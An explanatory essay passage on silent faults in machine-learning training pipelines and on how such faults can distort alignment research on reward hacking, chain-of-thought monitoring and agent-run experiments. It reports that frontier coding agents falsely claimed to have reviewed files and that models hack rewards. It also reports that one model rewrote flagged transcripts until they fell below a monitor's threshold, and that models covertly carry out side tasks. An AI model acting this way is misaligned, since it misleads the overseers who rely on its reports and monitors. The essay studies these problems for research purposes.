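*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis directly, by breaking working code on purpose. It contains 6,674 broken variants of 222 machine learning repositories. An AI agent, the injector, explores a working repository and adds plausible bugs wherever they fit in the data loading, preprocessing, model, training or evaluation code. A second procedure, the oracle, compares the clean and broken versions and selectively undoes changes to find which ones lower the model's performance.

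The agent under test receives the broken repository and an unrestricted command line, but not the clean version or any description of the bugs. The team then runs the repaired code in a fresh container and grades it on how much of the lost performance it recovers and on a review of the code against the oracle's findings. The review is important because an agent could recover the score by switching to a better model without fixing the bug.

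The benchmark built this way, BuggyMLEBench-Lite, has 88 tasks, one for each of 22 repositories at four levels of difficulty (nominally 1, 5, 10 and 50 bugs). In one repository that the team plotted, a single bug pushed the model's score below the median entry in the original Kaggle competition. The highest solve rate among 14 models was 95% (21 of 22 tasks) on the easiest level and 9% (2 of 22) on the hardest.

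The drop looks dramatic, but simple arithmetic could account for it. If an agent fixes each bug with a probability of 95%, and each repair is independent of the others, its chance of fixing all of them is

$$0.95^{5}=77\%,\qquad 0.95^{10}=60\%,\qquad 0.95^{50}=8\%$$

The last figure is very close to the reported 9%. The match may be partly luck, because real bugs interact and the best model on one level may not be the best on another. Still, the close match means that the fall from 95% to 9% is not evidence that the individual bugs became harder to find. The 95% figure is more relevant to someone with one silent fault in a pipeline.

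Wu and colleagues explain difficulty by the structure of the code. They measured ten features of eight public coding benchmarks and combined them into three scores: the size of the repository, the complexity of the links between its files, and the size of the patch (the change needed to fix it). They then fitted the share of tasks that models solve, $\pi$, with

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{repo}}\,z_{\text{repo}}+\beta_{\text{dep}}\,z_{\text{dep}}+\beta_{\text{patch}}\,z_{\text{patch}}$$

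Each $z$ measures how far a benchmark is above or below the average on that score. To get its Code Complexity Index, the team reverses the sign of the weighted sum and rescales it to run from 0 for the easiest of the eight benchmarks to 1 for the hardest. The index explains 95% of the variation in average solve rates. The formula also predicted each benchmark's average solve rate when fitted to the other seven, with an average error of only 4.8 percentage points. This is better evidence, because four fitted numbers can match eight benchmarks quite closely by chance.

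Patch size had the largest weight in the index, about three times that of the links between files. It makes sense as a measure of difficulty for ordinary bugs, where a long patch means many places to find and coordinate, but it would be a poor guide to the faults in the technical cases. The Adam discrepancy was caused by where one constant enters a formula. A KL estimate in the wrong place is a matter of one setting, as was vLLM's return of log-probabilities from before the temperature adjustment. The index would rate all of these as fairly easy for repositories of their size. They were hard because the code looked right and the run looked normal, which the number of changed lines doesn't measure.

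The planted bugs differ from those faults in other ways too. An agent asked to repair bugs knows that there are some, whereas an engineer with a disappointing reward curve has to consider that the idea doesn't work. A language model plants the bugs, so they may be the kinds of mistakes that language models readily think of and therefore readily find. The benchmark's repositories also contain code for Kaggle-style prediction problems with fixed training data, where a bug usually causes a repeatable drop in the score. In reinforcement learning, the drop may be smaller than the difference between two random seeds.

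There is some evidence that agents can learn this skill. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on bugs of increasing difficulty in 200 other repositories, after which it rivaled frontier models on their benchmark. It also improved on general programming tests, from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite and from 69% to 71% on LiveCodeBench. These gains suggest that the model learned something general about finding bugs, not just the patterns in the injected ones.

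### Bugs that raise no error

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, in which each task is a complete repository with a single training bug that never causes an error message. In one task, an epoch (a pass through the training data) finishes without processing any data. In another, a compiled optimizer keeps using old state for a weight that no longer receives a gradient. In a third, the code for a mixture-of-experts model reports a total loss that omits the auxiliary loss, an extra term that discourages the router from sending every token to the same few experts.

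The agent has to reproduce the fault, fix it, and run a command that exercises the affected behaviour. A hidden test then checks the repaired repository, and an AI judge reads the patch, the log of what the agent ran, and its written answer. The agent fails if its repair doesn't work, even if its explanation is good.

Requiring the agent to run its own check is sensible, because an agent's description of its work can be unreliable. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text documents and compared their reports with records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. More than half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report, which often claimed that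 the agent had read everything.

Runs in which the agent misreported its review missed almost twice as many planted defects as runs in which it opened every file. Letting the agent delegate to subagents increased the number of files it covered but did not make its reports honest. An agent's claim that it reviewed a training repository and found no problems is weak evidence without a log of the files it read and the checks it ran.

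The bugs in SilentTrain Bench are similar to the faults in the technical cases, but every task contains a bug, as in *BuggyMLE*. A test for reinforcement learning pipelines should include some repositories without bugs, so that an agent that always finds something to "fix" loses points. It should also give the agent only a training curve, a complaint such as "the reward fell after step 300", and a limited number of GPU hours, because deciding which experiment to run first is a large part of the skill.

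Grading such a test by the final reward would take too many seeds to be practical. The hidden test could instead use the exact numerical checks from the technical cases, such as the two-token gradient for the KL penalty and the comparison with a fresh sampler for the weight copy. An agent that only lowered the learning rate until the curve looked better would fail both.

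## Alignment experiments that rest on these pipelines

Alignment researchers use the same training loops to study how models learn to cheat or hide their intentions, and to test remedies. Their conclusions are usually about the model, but their experiments measure the combined effect of the model, the reward, the loss and the surrounding software. If a penalty has no effect, or a grader receives text it shouldn't, the training curves may look normal even though the conclusion is wrong.

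### Reward hacking as a cause of misalignment

A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by hardcoding a unit test's expected outputs. Safety researchers also worry about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of misalignment arising from reward hacking in production training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes this study as part of an effort to train misaligned models on purpose. The effort has produced such models, but Anthropic has not found that small changes to its production training readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. The company has limited confidence that this finding applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more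 capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in the study.

Results of this kind are sensitive to any setting that affects how often the model finds a hack or how strongly training reinforces it. They also depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

Suppose a model never solves a particular coding problem but tricks its tests once in 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts per group, only 0.8% of groups contain a hack. GRPO gives the hack in those groups an advantage of 2.65, about three times what it would get without the division by the standard deviation. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards the groups in which every attempt failed, so every group it keeps for this problem contains a hack. A team that switched from GRPO to DAPO might therefore see hacking, and any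 misalignment that follows from it, much earlier in training with the same model and the same problems.

A broken KL penalty could mislead in a different way. If the code differentiates the $k_1$ estimate in the loss, the penalty does nothing on average. A team that sees the model become misaligned despite the penalty might then conclude that staying close to the reference model offers no protection, even though the experiment did not test this.

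Anthropic's backup protection against emergent misalignment, *inoculation prompting*, depends on a similar detail. The training prompt describes the hack as permissible, so that learning the hack doesn't also teach the model to break rules. The trainer has to compute the token probabilities with that prompt still in the context. If the software that rebuilds the conversation drops the prompt, the update reinforces hacking in response to an ordinary request. The reward would rise whether or not the prompt was dropped, so the researchers might miss the bug and wrongly conclude that inoculation fails.

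A finding of no misalignment is also hard to interpret unless someone has measured how often the model hacked. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic hacks, the component flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded. In a second test, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts that the monitor had caught. It could make up to 50 edits per hack and see the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

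### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

The same Anthropic report discloses a fault in the company's training. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and safety teams read it for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is more informative if training never rewards or punishes it for its content. Otherwise the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before.

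A technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are learned graders. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

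To see how the error could change a model, suppose that two rollouts give the same answer, but one contains the thought "nobody will notice if I skip the last check". A grader given only the answers must score them the same, but a grader given the full rollouts might score the one with that thought 0.79 and the other 0.80. If they formed a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn these scores into advantages of −1 and +1. The 0.01 difference would then push the model to leave out the thought as strongly as if one answer had been right and the other wrong.

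The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this could have happened directly, because reward code that can see the reasoning may still ignore it. Anthropic does not know whether the error had a significant effect, but says it may have influenced the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one mildly reassuring test, the model solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding information in its choice of words. The test does not rule out a habit of leaving information out of the reasoning altogether.

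The fault also makes other safety measurements harder to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a side task, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Either greater capability or training that discouraged some thoughts could explain the increase. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 cannot separate these explanations, because both models had the fault.

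Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood guesses that the latest error arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

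Redwood suggests auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.02%. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. A second check can run automatically on far more episodes. It changes only the reasoning in a rollout and recomputes the reward. The reward should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the grader. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger fault in a few hours, and that a reliable process for preventing such faults would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time.

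The practical harm so far is probably small, because Anthropic's risk assessment does not rely much on reading the model's reasoning. But a lab that planned to rely on this kind of monitoring could have had the same fault and would not have seen it in its training curves. One of the Redwood authors suspects that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think these incidents are the main cause. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward.

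### Random rewards and better maths scores

A reward curve can look normal despite a fault, and a rising test score can be just as misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, improved even when trained on random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on the same problems with different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

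| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

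Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* points out that the coin flip is the only one of these rewards whose advantages don't depend on what the model writes. Its average effect on every token should therefore be zero. This also rules out dividing by answer length and sampling with slightly wrong probabilities as explanations, because they only reweight an advantage that averages zero for every answer. Clipping, however, favours tokens that are already likely, even when the rewards are random.

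The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* gives this clipping bias as the explanation. According to the paper, clipping amplifies habits from pretraining, and Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

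This habit can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the model would have scored 57.6% with code in 90% of its answers and 60.9% with code in all of them. The model trained on coin flips scored 70.8%. At least nine of the 21 points must come from something else, such as better formatting or recalled answers.

Contamination is a strong candidate to explain the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations do. They suggest that a better prompt or a better way of extracting answers might have produced similar gains without any training.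 The table is consistent with this, since a reward for boxing the answer raised the score by 13.8 points. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the untrained model was so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one could sometimes raise its score a lot.

The evidence on clipping is contradictory. According to an outside summary of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards gave no reliable gain once the team turned clipping off. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient more faithfully. With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left the model's maths performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start. These results support the idea that GRPO is biased, but not that random rewards reliably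 help.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion about clipping. Using Shao and colleagues' settings, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes.

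That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks because, with random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages out, whereas a bias pushes in the same direction every time. Noise 17 times as large as the bias would shrink to the bias's size when averaged over about 300 answers, and a training run uses many thousands. The runs without clipping are better evidence, though they conflict with the ablation in the original study.

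Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. But their formulas don't explain why a model would improve. If 12 of 16 answers are right, correct rewards give the right answers a total advantage of 3, before any division by the standard deviation. With random rewards, that total averages exactly 0, with a standard deviation of 0.87. With 8 right answers, the average is still 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A stronger model therefore trains with less noise, which would make its curve smoother, but it gets no additional useful signal.

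The team also saw gains in a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. But both the base Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorized answers might explain these gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Alignment experiments that use reinforcement learning should include a control model trained with random rewards. If a team rewards honest answers and an honesty benchmark improves, random rewards might have produced much of the same improvement, for instance because training made the answers easier for the grader to parse. The control would measure this. It doubles the training compute, and the team should repeat it with several seeds and at least two model families, but without it the team cannot tell what the reward contributed.

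### Agents as alignment researchers

AI agents are now running experiments like these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks.

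Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never saw. The score on each benchmark was the fraction by which the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's result on even one benchmark.

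For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people chose, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which can easily happen to an untested first attempt when the score is a geometric mean.

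Very little of this work used reinforcement learning. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% used SFT, 28% used preference optimization, and 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs under different conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the rarity of reinforcement learning to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can keep a sampler and a trainer in agreement.

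The agents wrote their own training programs, but the researchers supplied the benchmarks, the evaluator, the monitor and the system for sharing results. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on simulated conversations that test for the ten failures. The released model scored 72%. The result is impressive for choosing data, but the agent did not have to design or repair the training method.

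Silent faults can still occur in such short runs. Gemma 2, the model in the deception experiment, limits the size of its attention scores, and some faster attention kernels skip that step. Training then runs without an error but computes the wrong loss. The best human proposal for reducing deception included a warning about this and specified the slower kernel, which the agents' best method also used. The agents evidently either knew about the problem or copied a configuration that avoided it. Both are easier than diagnosing the problem from a strange loss curve.

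The supplied evaluator strongly influenced the conclusions. To protect general ability, it rejected any model that did significantly worse on tests of knowledge, maths or following instructions. The instruction test had only 200 prompts, so a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the evaluator to reject a model. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With four times as many prompts, the evaluator would have caught drops of about 6 points, and it would have rejected all five of those methods if their drops are real.

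Another check, for whether a model refused harmless requests too often, mattered even more in a week-long run on GLM-4-32B, in which the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best model that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the study would have reported more than twice the improvement, partly because a model that refuses more looks safer.

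### One pipeline for many experiments

This study is a good argument for shared infrastructure. Agents could test hundreds of ideas because none of them had to build an evaluator first, and each agent cost only about $4 an hour. In the sycophancy experiments, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents couldn't see each other's results, although each condition was a single run. If agents choose data and objectives well but are less reliable at writing inference code, a tested pipeline lets them skip the part they are worst at.

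The argument against sharing is that a silent fault would affect every experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a misaligned model is aligned.

If ten teams each build their own pipeline, and each pipeline has a 10% chance of a serious fault, one of the ten results will be wrong on average, and it will probably disagree with the others. If all ten teams share one pipeline with the same 10% chance, the average is still one wrong result, but either all ten results are sound or all ten are wrong in the same way, and their agreement looks like successful replication. Sharing reduces the average number of errors only if the teams spend some of the time they save on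 testing the common code. If that testing cuts the chance of a fault to 1%, the average falls to 0.1 wrong results, but comparing the experiments still won't reveal any fault that remains.

Faults can also spread without a common trainer. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study posted their code with their results so that other agents could extend it, and a bug in a high-scoring method could have spread this way. A model that learned to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning could also pass that behavior to its successor, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones.

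How much a training fault matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude. The evaluator in the agents' study tested finished models, so a bug in the training code could not by itself make a deceptive model look honest, but it could make the explanation of the results wrong. On sycophancy, agents restricted to SFT closed at most 6.0% of the gap, compared with 18.7% when they could add a KL term and 26.4% with no restrictions. The researchers concluded that the training objective mattered more than the data. A fault in the SFT code could have produced the same pattern, and the monitor might have missed it, because it compared the code with its written description without checking whether the code computed the right gradient. A fault in the evaluator would be worse, since it could make a harmful model look safe.

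On balance, the case for sharing is stronger, partly because common code is easier to test. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's error came from too many groups writing their own reward code. A single function that removed the reasoning before any grader saw the rollout would have prevented this. If that function failed, the reasoning would appear in every episode, and anyone who inspected one would see it. Comparisons between experiments would still miss such a fault, so a lab should also rerun its most important experiments on a second pipeline that shares as little code as possible with the first.
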